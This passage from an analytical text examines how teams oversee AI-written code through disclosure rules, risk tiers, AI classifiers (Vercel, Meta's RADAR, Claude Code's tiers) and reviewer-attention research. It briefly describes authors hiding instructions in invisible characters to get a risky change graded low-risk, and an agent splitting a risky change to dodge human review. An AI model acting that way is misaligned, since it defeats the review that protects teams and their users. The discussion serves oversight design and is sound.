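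Aviation researchers have tested whether feeling accountable makes people check more. In *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran one experiment with students and another with commercial pilots used to highly automated cockpits. Both groups carried out simulated flight tasks with automated aids, and the researchers looked for errors of omission and commission. In both experiments, participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors.

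This comparison separates people by how accountable they felt, so it can't rule out that careful people both check more and feel more responsible. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a project imposes a rule. A developer who adds the same sign-off line to 44 changes a month may soon stop feeling accountable when adding it. The tasks differ too, since a pilot can often check an automated aid against another instrument in moments, while a developer needs fifteen minutes to read even a modest diff. A simulator session also can't reproduce months of routine. The experiments give some reason to expect that accountability helps, but they can't show how much a sign-off rule would improve code.

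The participants who did better felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, not only for the result. A team could therefore ask the author to write what she checked, such as "I tried orders of £49.99, £50 and £50.01", instead of "I take full responsibility". An agent can invent either statement, but a reviewer can test the first by asking a question about it or repeating the check.

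### Rules that depend on honesty

Reviewers often can't tell whether an AI system wrote a change, and under the Rust policy they don't have to. The policy warns that style is not evidence and that people writing in a second language and neurodivergent people are among the most likely to be falsely accused. Reviewers with doubts should report them privately to the moderators. Telltale signs also stop working once people know about them. Nelson mentioned that some AI-assisted submissions cited "git diff --check" as verification, though that command mainly checks for stray spaces. The first reply in the discussion thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* joked that the project would now need another signal.

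Even an honest author may not know what to disclose. Another participant in that thread asked whether the rule covered dictation software that uses a language model to correct misheard words, and editors that complete a line of code. Rust's policy treats completions like any other AI output but says most will probably fall under its exception for trivial changes, which still requires disclosure. One of Debian's losing proposals noted that contributors may use such tools without realizing it and left the judgment to them.

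The Rust policy concedes that many of its clauses are unenforceable. It is meant to remove the excuse of not knowing, so that a contributor has to either follow the rule or break it deliberately. That is a reasonable aim in a community where people care about their standing. Chen and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarize, found more disclosure in projects that had adopted explicit AI policies. Those projects may differ from the rest in other ways, but the finding is consistent with people following rules that nobody can enforce.

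The more difficult problem is that disclosing AI use can put the author at a disadvantage. Kernel contributors who disclose it can expect extra scrutiny, and Rust reviewers may refuse AI-written changes altogether. The survey asked about a change that restructures code without altering its behavior and has passed its tests. Without further explanation, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept the change if a human wrote it, compared with 19.7% if an AI system did. The true gap is likely to be smaller, because the AI question always came second and asked specifically about human explanation. Reviewers may also act differently from how they answer surveys, since the AI label made no detectable difference in the experiment by Singh and colleagues.

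An author who expects harsher treatment for disclosing AI use still has a reason to stay silent. Suppose disclosure delays a change by two days, and the project discovers one hidden use in twenty. An author who cares only about time would disclose only if getting caught set them back more than forty days, and a first warning sets them back far less.

Supporters of disclosure reply that it does not imply poor work. Long before AI systems wrote code, programmers acknowledged code they copied from other projects, partly out of courtesy and partly because some licenses require it, and they were expected to do so even if they had read the code carefully. Knowing where code came from helps a reviewer judge how much thought went into which parts. Disclosure may lead to a stricter review, depending on the size of the change and who submitted it. A written policy can also protect people who disclose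 by barring reviewers from rejecting a change merely because an AI system produced it.

This reply explains convincingly why reviewers need the information, but people who disclose AI use are protected only where a project chooses to protect them. Rust forbids harassing people over AI use, yet lets any reviewer decline their code. Debian holds all contributions to the same standard, which removes most of the penalty for disclosing AI use, but its reviewers may not learn that a change is AI-written. A team inside a company could combine the two approaches by requiring disclosure and asking for the same explanation and tests whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The developer who labels her free-delivery change as AI-written would then have to give her reviewer only what a colleague who typed the same lines would.

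## Matching human review to risk

Size limits, second approvals and author duties mostly apply to all changes alike, so new wording for a help page joins the same queue as a new way of calculating refunds. The fifteen overloaded reviewers from the earlier example can carefully read 18,000 of the 37,200 lines their team writes each week. Without a rule for choosing those lines, the choice depends on who submits first and who presses reviewers hardest. A *risk tier* is a class of changes that must receive the same amount of human review. Teams that use tiers let the safest changes merge without a human reviewer, so that reviewers have time to read the rest carefully.

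### How a change gets its tier

Suppose agents submit three changes to the online shop in one morning: new wording for the help page, a date filter for each customer's list of orders, and a new refund calculation. A tiered policy handles each of them in four steps:

1. Identify what the change touches, such as payment code or the structure of the database.
2. Grade it as low, medium or high risk.
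3. Require no human approval, one or two, depending on the grade.
4. Audit the grades later and correct the rules that produced the wrong ones.

A team can base a change's risk grade on a checklist. At Ona, which sells AI tools to software teams, a change is low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and doesn't touch database migrations, the message formats that services use to exchange data, infrastructure or test settings, login or permission code, or audit logging or monitoring. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains that software applies the checklist because engineers would be tempted to grade their own changes too low.

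With only a list of sensitive files, you can't tell a new refund formula from a corrected spelling mistake in the same file. The web-hosting company Vercel therefore has an AI classifier read each diff, as it describes in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The classifier must quote and explain lines from the diff before grading the change's risk. Two fixed rules override the grade: any change to 100 or more files is high-risk, and files with designated code owners always need a human reviewer.

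Rewind gives AI less influence over the decision. According to North, more than a dozen specialized AI reviewers report what they find, and ordinary code turns the findings into a grade. That code requires a human reviewer for any change to logins, secrets, encryption or the rules on who may approve later changes, regardless of what the AI reviewers report. An AI system drafted the list of protected files for each repository, and people corrected the lists one by one.

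When a risk tier requires human review, requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because a bot's approval can satisfy that rule on GitHub. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends requiring a review from code owners instead.

### When human review pays

A simple rule can decide how many reviewers a change deserves. Human review pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the change contains a serious defect, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review.

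Suppose *p* is 2% and *d* is 40%. If the defect would cost the shop $5,000, the review is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000, or $40. If it would cost $500,000, the review is worth $4,000. Fifteen minutes of an engineer who costs $100 an hour comes to $25, so both reviews are worth more than they cost, not counting the time the author spends waiting. But if tests and machine review have already cut *p* to 0.5%, the review for a $5,000 defect is worth only $10, and the team should skip it.

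For a second reviewer, *d* is only the share of defects that the second person adds. In the earlier table, two reviewers who each catch 40% and tend to miss the same defects catch 52% together, so the second adds 12 percentage points. Applied to the shop's three changes, the rule produces all three numbers of approvals:

| Change | *p* | *L* | First review is worth | Second review is worth | Approvals that pay at $25 each |
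|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help page wording | 0.5% | $5,000 | $10 | $3 | None |
| Order filter | 2% | $5,000 | $40 | $12 | One |
| Refund calculation | 2% | $500,000 | $4,000 | $1,200 | Two |

Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the review a change needs depends almost entirely on its blast radius, which corresponds to *L*. This emphasis is sensible because *L* can easily differ a hundredfold between two changes, while one attentive reviewer is unlikely to be a hundred times better than another. But if the reviewer approves the refund calculation without reading it, *d* falls to zero and the review is worth nothing, however much money is at stake.

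Nobody knows these numbers exactly, and the rule leaves out what reviewers learn from reading. It also assumes that the team has time for every worthwhile review. Reviewers on an overloaded team should start with the changes that have the largest *p* × *d* × *L* per minute of reading.

### The Claude Code team's tiers

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The Claude Code team published its review process in October 2026. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, Wang (2026) says the aim is for most changes to merge with at most one person involved, without a rise in reverts or incidents. That person can be the author, so a change can meet the aim even if no second person has looked at it.

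Every change first goes through tests, a security review by software and a review by Claude, in which several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. Unresolved findings block the merge. A classifier then assigns one of three tiers, which the Japanese trade publication @IT sets out in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*:

| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
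|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a feature flag | None, if the automated checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and Claude's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when its tier doesn't require it, and changes to some files always need it. Whoever merges a small or medium-sized change is normally expected to fix it if it breaks.

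From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team reported these figures itself and gave no comparison group. The number of reverts may still have increased. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes.

The share of changes reverted can fall even if the team doesn't improve. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20, or 2%. Its agents then add 1,200 trivial changes, and the team reverts three of them. That makes 23 reverts in 2,200 changes, or about 1%, even though the team still reverts 2% of the original kind of change. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish revert rates for each tier.

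Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a review tool, Code Review, which its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes as the system it runs on nearly every change of its own. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that at launch Anthropic said approving changes was "still a human call", and that a review cost $15 to $25. At that price, a machine review costs nearly as much as the fifteen-minute human review in the example. Machine review can be far cheaper, since Rewind pays about $0.73 per change for its AI reviewers. These prices don't show which tool finds more defects.

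No person checks lowest-tier changes after the automated reviewers do, so those reviewers' blind spots matter more there. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) calls the process good but objects that every automated reviewer in it is Claude. In paddo's own records, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). That rate would be alarming in the lowest tier, but one developer's records can't establish that it applies there, and lowest-tier changes are probably simpler than the ones for which he wanted a second opinion.

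### Meta's RADAR

Meta's system, RADAR, is larger, and Meta has described it in more detail. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer grew 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. RADAR approves and merges some changes without a human reviewer and sends the rest to people.

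Its central component is a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident, which is close to *p* in the decision rule. The model ranks changes by this estimate, and each team chooses a cutoff. At a cutoff of 20%, for example, only the safest fifth of changes qualify. In the paper's example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If ten changes in 1,000 cause incidents, the 100 flagged changes contain six of them and the other 900 contain four. A flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful changes go unflagged.

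RADAR therefore doesn't rely on the score alone. Many of the AI-written changes come from runbooks, fixed instructions for one kind of edit, such as deleting unused code. One of these changes has to pass several checks before it can merge without a person:

1. The runbook must have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and have few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers.
2. The change must stay out of open-source code and code that falls under US financial reporting law.
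3. Its risk score must be below the cutoff, which is 50% for runbooks with a strong record and 20% for others.
4. An AI reviewer must classify every edit as a safe type, such as added logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change must wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge per day. Conversions that involve no AI generation can skip the AI review, because people have already approved the conversion itself. The default cutoff for human-written changes is much stricter, at the safest 5%. Changes that pass can merge immediately and get a human review afterwards, and those that also pass a further set of checks can skip that review.

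RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Meta reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that Meta expects to be safe, so its rates should be lower even if its review adds nothing. The useful comparison would be between similar low-risk changes with and without human review. Meta did not assign changes at random, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other differences could influence the results.

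A footnote gives more direct evidence about *d*. Experts examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If so, human review of those changes would not have helped, although experts who know how an incident ended may find it hard to judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close. The 35% cut in median review time is possible, but it also compares changes of different difficulty.

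### Vercel and the auditors

Vercel removed mandatory human review for low-risk changes in its largest shared repository, which receives over 400 changes a week. People had been approving more than half of these changes without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Kacee Taylor, Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, worked on the new policy from the beginning. Vercel says it remained compliant with SOC 2 throughout, since such standards don't specifically require manual review, but it doesn't report an outside auditor's opinion of the exemption.

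The classifier first graded changes without showing engineers its reasoning, while the team spent about three weeks correcting its instructions. Then it posted each grade with an explanation that engineers could dispute. Low-risk changes began merging without a human reviewer only after these two stages. Vercel had decided beforehand to stop the experiment if the revert rate exceeded three times its usual 1.7%, if rollbacks rose as sharply, or if engineers turned against it.

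Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and reverted none. It reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed. Average time to merge in the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9, and 58% of changes now merge without a human reviewer.

The result is encouraging, but the two groups are hard to compare. Vercel reports that 43% of low-risk changes received voluntary reviews. The 513 changes in the second group are also 43% of the combined total, so they seem to be the ones somebody chose to have reviewed. People may have asked for a review when they had doubts. In 70% of these voluntary reviews, the reviewer left no comment, so the experiment mostly compares unreviewed changes with changes approved without comment. It supports Vercel's view that such approvals caught little, but it doesn't show what careful reading would have caught.

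Other companies satisfy auditors by having a person do the final merge. At Ona, the AI can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it, and Ona treats that merge as the approval for SOC 2. Rewind requires a person to merge anything an agent wrote. It also prepared two documents for its auditors, one listing the mechanism and evidence for each audit requirement and the other assessing thirteen ways the system could fail. These documents are useful records, but clicking "merge" has the same weakness as clicking "approve".

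### When the classifier is wrong

Risk tiers protect against high-risk changes only if the classifier recognizes them. If a team merges 50 high-risk changes a week and the classifier misses 10% of them, five merge each week without the intended human review, or about 260 a year.

Missing those five high-risk changes can cost more than the team saves by skipping low-risk reviews. Assume, as before, that a review costs $25 and is worth $10 on a low-risk change and $4,000 on a high-risk one. Skipping review saves a net $15 on each of the 950 low-risk changes, or $14,250 a week, but loses a net $3,975 on each of the five missed high-risk changes, or $19,875. The team would be $5,625 a week worse off than if it had reviewed all 1,000 changes with the same care.

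But an overloaded team can't review 1,000 changes with the same care, which is why it wanted tiers. If the time saved by tiers helps reviewers catch more of the defects in the 45 high-risk changes they still see, each extra percentage point in *d* is worth $4,500 a week. Raising *d* from 40% to 41.25% would cover the loss, and raising it to 50% would be worth $45,000 a week. The policy therefore depends on how people use that time. If they use it to write more code, the team gives up some protection for little gain in safety.

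At Vercel, the number of changes per reviewer fell from 13 a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers seem to have read these changes more closely, though the classifier's warning on each high-risk change may have prompted some of those comments. People still approved 11.9% of high-risk changes hastily, down from 12.4%. In the one rollback that involved an incident, a person had approved the change after the classifier correctly graded it as high-risk.

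The miss rate in the example is also realistic. Vercel's classifier labels 93% of changes affecting data integrity and 92% of security changes as high-risk, so it lets 7% and 8% through as low-risk. Some of those may be harmless, and the rule on code owners should catch others. Vercel prefers false alarms to misses, and the costs in the example support that preference. A false alarm, which sends a low-risk change to a reviewer, wastes $15, so one miss costs as much as 265 false alarms.

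Vercel's classifier grades a change as low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which works against that preference. A classifier that reads only the diff, title and description would probably not flag the discount cache from the earlier example, because only an owner of the code could see the danger.

An author can also try to mislead the classifier, for instance by hiding instructions in characters people can't see. Vercel strips these characters and never automatically approves changes from unknown contributors. It says the worst outcome of a successful attack is that one low-risk change gets approved without review. That seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a risky change graded as low-risk.

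Audits can find misgraded changes, but small random samples find them slowly. In the example, the low-risk group contains 955 changes, five of them placed there by mistake. An engineer who rereads 50 at random each week has about a 24% chance of seeing at least one of the five, and about a two-in-three chance over four weeks. Vercel lets engineers report a wrong grade with one click, which takes little effort but works only for changes that somebody looks at. A team can learn faster by running old changes that caused incidents through the classifier, with the outcome withheld. The Claude Code team already collects such changes to test its AI reviewer.

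### Pressure to widen the low-risk tier

A team that adopts risk tiers sees the benefits immediately, because changes merge in minutes and fewer people complain about waiting. Problems caused by lighter review are rare and may appear months later. After each quarter without visible problems, moving another kind of change into the low tier seems like an obvious step.

Meta moved its cutoff from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that widening the tier didn't harm safety, but the revert and incident rates they report cover all the changes that RADAR has reviewed. A team that widens a tier needs separate rates for the newly admitted changes, which by design are riskier than the ones already in it. Suppose the first 100,000 changes cause one incident and the next 100,000 cause ten. The combined rate of 5.5 per 100,000 may still look excellent compared with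 the rest of the company, even though the new changes cause incidents ten times as often as the old ones. One part of Meta has set its cutoff for bot-written changes so loosely that the risk score effectively no longer filters them, which leaves the AI reviewer to catch more of the risky ones.

Targets add to the pressure. Rewind aimed to have AI alone approve 30% to 40% of changes and reached about 40% early on. North expects the figure to fall as the system covers more new code, and says he cares more about bad approvals than about the figure. But a manager who sees it fall below target could raise it again by relaxing the rules. The Claude Code team measures human approvals per change and wants fewer of them, with revert and incident rates as the limit. It doesn't yet have a circuit breaker to tighten approvals automatically when those rates rise. @IT reports that the team's engineers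 want one before they let more changes merge without human approval, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also notes that the team lacks a control it wants.

Some of the evidence that companies cite for letting AI approve more changes is weak. Rewind reports that when people also reviewed changes its bot had approved, they agreed about 99% of the time, but reviewers who approve nearly everything would agree with nearly any bot. North also repeats a point from Intercom, a customer-service software company, that all of Intercom's past outages followed human-approved changes. If nearly all changes had human approval at the time, nearly all outages would follow a human-approved change, however good the reviewers were. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI alone approves 19.2% of changes, and the company's agent refuses large ones.

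Stark reports that Ona's engineers began writing smaller, more focused changes because large ones were more likely to need a human reviewer. He counts this as a benefit, and it often will be, but an agent can also split a risky change into parts that can each skip human review. Ona's merged changes also rose from 1,316 to 4,149 in four weeks with a team of about the same size, so the time saved on review seems to have gone at least partly into more output. Ona published no revert or incident figures alongside those numbers.

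A team can make the criteria for letting low-risk changes skip human review harder to alter than an ordinary setting. Ona requires its head of product design and engineering to approve any change to the criteria, the AI reviewer's instructions or the reviewer's underlying model. At Rewind, a decision to silence a type of warning expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. A team could expand its low-risk tier in a similar way, by adding one kind of change at a time, counting its reverts and incidents separately, and returning it to human review on a fixed date unless those counts support keeping it in the low-risk tier.

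## Checking that reviewers understand the change

Risk tiers can give reviewers enough time to read a dangerous change, but they don't ensure that anyone reads it. At Vercel, people still approved about 12% of high-risk changes hastily after tiers had more than halved their workload. An approval shows only that someone clicked a button, even if that person is a code owner or senior engineer. A team that wants evidence of understanding has to ask reviewers for something that is hard to produce without reading the change.

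### Rationales, checklists and questions

A team can ask a reviewer for a written *rationale*, a short explanation of why she thinks a change is safe to merge. Suppose an agent rewrites an online shop's refund calculation so that customers who return part of an order get the right share of what they paid. "Looks good, tests pass" gives the team little evidence that the reviewer understood the change. "A customer who paid £54 for three shirts gets £18 back for one; I didn't check orders paid with a gift card" includes a case that a colleague can check and a gap to follow up on. However, an AI system can write the same rationale from the diff in seconds, so it doesn't prove that the reviewer worked through the case herself.

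A checklist reminds reviewers of points they might otherwise forget, such as rounding, gift cards and customers who click "refund" twice. Doctors use checklists to interrupt snap diagnoses. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites research suggesting that such interruptions at the moment of decision improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. After forty changes, though, ticking six boxes can become as automatic as clicking "approve". A checklist is harder to fill in blindly if it asks for a value, such as the refund on one shirt, instead of a tick.

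A merge gate can also require the reviewer to answer questions before the change is merged. Software can mark multiple-choice answers, but someone who guesses at three questions with four options each has about a 16% chance of getting at least two right, and will eventually pass if the gate allows retries. Open questions are harder to guess, but a person or an AI system has to mark the answers, and the reviewer can also get the answers from an AI system. Questions that software writes from the diff alone will also tend to cover the code that is there and miss the gift cards that the agent left out.

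All of this takes time away from reading. If the changes in the earlier example averaged 61 lines, each of the fifteen overloaded reviewers would receive about 41 a week. Writing for five minutes on each would take more than three of the reviewer's five hours, so a team should probably reserve these demands for its high-risk tier.

### Judging the code before seeing the machine's verdict

A reviewer who reads a machine's assessment first may check the assessment instead of the code. Buçinca and her co-authors tested ways to prevent this with 199 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong.

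Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group answered without AI.

| Design | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
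|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, without lowering overall accuracy. It also cut the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But people without AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion over a simple delay.

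On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. The difference wasn't significant, although the paper reports that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more from them, at least when the researchers counted only fully correct answers. The experiment is decent evidence that forcing reduces blind agreement, but choosing ingredients for fifteen minutes is very different from reviewing code every working day, so it is a poor guide to how much forcing would help reviewers or how much they would resent it.

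Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs, and 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carried out 72 reviews. Each developer was asked to do one review with no machine help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers wrote the last one themselves but presented it as automatic.

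Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had raised. They mostly commented on the places the machine review pointed to, while developers without a machine review commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who started from ChatGPT's review found more low-severity problems but not more high-severity ones. Neither kind of machine review saved time, because developers had to check whether each comment was right, and neither made them more confident.

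The study used GPT-4, which is now old, and current AI reviewers probably find more serious problems. But developers focused on the AI's comments even when its list of problems was complete. Better comments may therefore not stop developers from narrowing their attention, which does harm wherever the AI has missed something.

An experiment by Spadini and colleagues complicates this account. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers in the experiment who saw a comment about one bug did not overlook other kinds of bug, and that the comment reminded them of a kind they seldom looked for. Perhaps reviewers treat a single comment as a hint but a full review as a finished job. A team could hide the machine's comments until the reviewer has recorded her own concerns. Tufano and colleagues didn't test that, but it closely resembles the decide-first design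 in the meal experiment.

Experiments on AI-written code have mostly tested labels. Singh and colleagues found that labels made no detectable difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman and colleagues, summarizes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues. Its 28 participants checked AI-written code more in some ways, and performed better by some measures, when they knew where the code came from. They were repairing the code, not deciding whether to merge it. Neither experiment tested a rationale, a checklist or a quiz.

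### Directing attention within a change

Reviewers also give more attention to the files their tool shows first. GitHub and Gerrit list files alphabetically. Fregnan and colleagues studied 219,476 changes from 138 popular Java projects and found that files near the top received more comments, even after adjusting for factors such as the number of added lines.

They then planted two defects in a five-file change and showed it to 106 participants. One file failed to give a discount to customers whose membership level qualified for one. Another lacked a "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost for UK orders. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw them the other way round. The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference to the odds of finding the shipping defect.

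Odds that are 64% lower correspond to a smaller drop in probability. If 60% of reviewers find the defect in the first file, about 35% find it in the last. Only one of the two defects showed this effect, so the experiment is mixed evidence that attention fades during a review. Still, the change had at most 315 lines, so file order can matter even in a change within a 400-line limit.

A tool could put the files that most need attention first. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites research by Bagirov and colleagues on the IntelliJ IDEA project, where sorting files by diff size placed the most problematic ones higher than alphabetical order did. *Does Order Matter?* suggests showing heatmaps of reviewers' attention and warning reviewers before approval if they have focused on only a few files. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a study of workflows for reviewing AI-written changes, reports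 that CodeRabbit and Harness AI already offer versions of a walk-through or overview of the change.

Meta has gone further with a system called ARCTIC, which Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) present in *From Code Review to Code Critique*. It has three parts:

1. *Intent* works out why the developer wanted the change, from her conversation with the coding agent and from linked documents.
2. *Drift* describes in words what the code does and scores how far this departs from the intent, from 0 for a perfect match to 100.
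3. *Spotlight* picks out the few regions of the diff that most need a person's attention and explains why.

If a developer asked only for a new refund calculation and the agent also deleted the limit on refunds per day, the drift score should rise. Harmless extras don't raise the score.

The drift model's grade matched the human grade on 64% of 118 changes, using a five-grade scale, and was usually only one grade off on the rest. Between two versions of a change, drift fell by 5.76 points more when the author could see the score than when she couldn't. But authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and a second statistical test fell slightly short of the usual significance threshold.

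Spotlight is much less reliable. Meta tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found a real problem. In about 10% of them, one of its top five findings pointed to the right place, compared with 3% for Meta's older AI reviewer. Spotlight reported no findings on about 42% of the 208. The published scores imply that it also reported none on about 62% of the changes without a known problem. If one change in ten has a problem, a change with no findings from Spotlight still has about a 7% chance of having one.

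This matters because Meta lets authors vouch for their own changes when drift is low and Spotlight finds nothing, and some of these changes merge without a colleague reviewing them first. Meta has attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but it reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Maddila and colleagues call this acceptable for an early system. They don't say how many changes were self-reviewed. The 0.33% could be one revert in 300 changes or ten in 3,000, so the difference may be due to chance.

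Machine comments can also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong subjects. At Meta, 2% of the AI reviewer's comments concerned security, compared with 19% of human comments. Part of that gap comes from sampling, because the human sample included only comments that had led to a fix. But if reviewers follow the machine's comments as closely as Tufano's participants did, a tool that rarely comments on security will make them less likely to think about it.

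### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The measures described so far assume that reviewers could judge a change if they tried. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that this will remain true, writing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer."

Mitchell and colleagues start from what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. People need practice at a task and a clear picture of what is going on to step in when a machine fails, but they have less of both as the machine does more. Approving its work becomes routine, and people make routine decisions by rules of thumb, such as trusting any code that passes its tests. When a rare and serious failure comes, the reviewer is out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train AI systems on people's approvals. Tired reviewers would then teach the next system to produce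 work that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right.

This is a position paper without an experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who check someone else's work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite stronger evidence from randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), but those experiments also studied people using AI to do a task. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. This is a good reason to worry about a developer who prompts an agent all day and then approves the result. The finding is less relevant to a reviewer who reads forty changes a week closely, because close reading is practice too. People seem to lose skills that they hand over to a machine, but the evidence doesn't yet show that careful oversight causes this loss.

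Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents the way they did with search engines. They argue that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users authorize actions in a plan that is already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time.

They recommend four forms of what they call strategic friction:

- *Pre-commitment*: the person records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation.
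- *Delay and choice*: she decides whether and when to see the AI system's output.
- *Reasoning probes*: at high-stakes moments, the tool asks a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"
- *Action gating*: the agent can't take a consequential step until she has explicitly verified it, and it may have to offer her several options.

Friction on every change would add to the fatigue the paper warns about, so the paper also advises companies to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgment. It recommends enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and no output targets that punish scrutiny. The last may matter most on an overloaded team, where a reviewer who answers every probe thoughtfully falls further behind than one who doesn't.

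### Planted defects and reading times

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest testing whether reviewers still notice errors by planting a known defect in the agent's output. A reviewer who misses it may need a break, a different task or more training. In code review, the team also needs a merge gate that blocks the change until someone removes the defect, because the test could otherwise release a real bug.

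Suppose a reviewer catches 9 of 20 planted defects, or 45%. With so few defects, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 26% to 66%. If she catches 12 of 20 the next quarter, she seems to have improved by 15 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16-point fall to a 46-point rise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 15-point improvement, the team would have to plant about 170 defects for her each quarter.

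A team can measure its overall catch rate more precisely than any one reviewer's. If fifteen reviewers each get 20 planted defects and together catch 135 of the 300, the rate is again 45%, but the interval narrows to between 39% and 51%. The true interval is somewhat wider because reviewers differ in skill. Planted defects can therefore help a team test whether a new policy works, but they are a poor basis for ranking reviewers.

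The result also depends on which defects the team plants. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, file order affected the detection of the two defects differently, and Tufano and colleagues left out bugs that crash the program because those would have been too easy to find. If a team changes the mix of defects between quarters, the catch rate can change even though reviewers read the same way. Reviewers who know that any change could contain a planted defect may also read more carefully, which is welcome, or start running an AI system over each diff to find the defects. A reviewer who catches all twenty may still not have considered whether the refund change was a good idea.

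Reading times are easier to collect. A team can block approval until the reviewer has had the diff open for a minimum time, but she can leave it open without reading it. A long minimum also makes her wait when a change is simple. A short one can still catch approvals that were too fast for anyone to have read the code. For example, approving 400 lines in 40 seconds would mean reading 36,000 lines an hour. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment doesn't support such a timer, because participants spent it thinking before they saw the machine's answer.

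Mitchell and colleagues would look at trends instead. They treat it as a warning if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, if complex work takes no longer to review than simple work, or if a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive, because a reviewer who has learned the code well also gets faster and asks less. The research on habituation has the same problem. The software that Fregnan and colleagues used recorded which files were on the screen, which is better than timing how long a page is open, but a file can be on the screen without the reviewer reading it.

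Any of these measures will become less reliable once managers set targets for it, because people will work toward the number (Goodhart's law). Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data in performance evaluations. A reviewer whose missed traps appear in her annual evaluation has good reason to resent the traps and avoid reviewing. A team can reduce this risk by announcing the tests beforehand, showing individual results only to the reviewer, and giving managers only totals.

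### Comprehension audits

Asking people about their work can test understanding more deeply than a timer or a planted defect. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this in the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, several of which report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Their *comprehension audit* works as follows:

1. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, spend long enough there to learn its systems. They watch for warning signs, such as fewer review comments per line.
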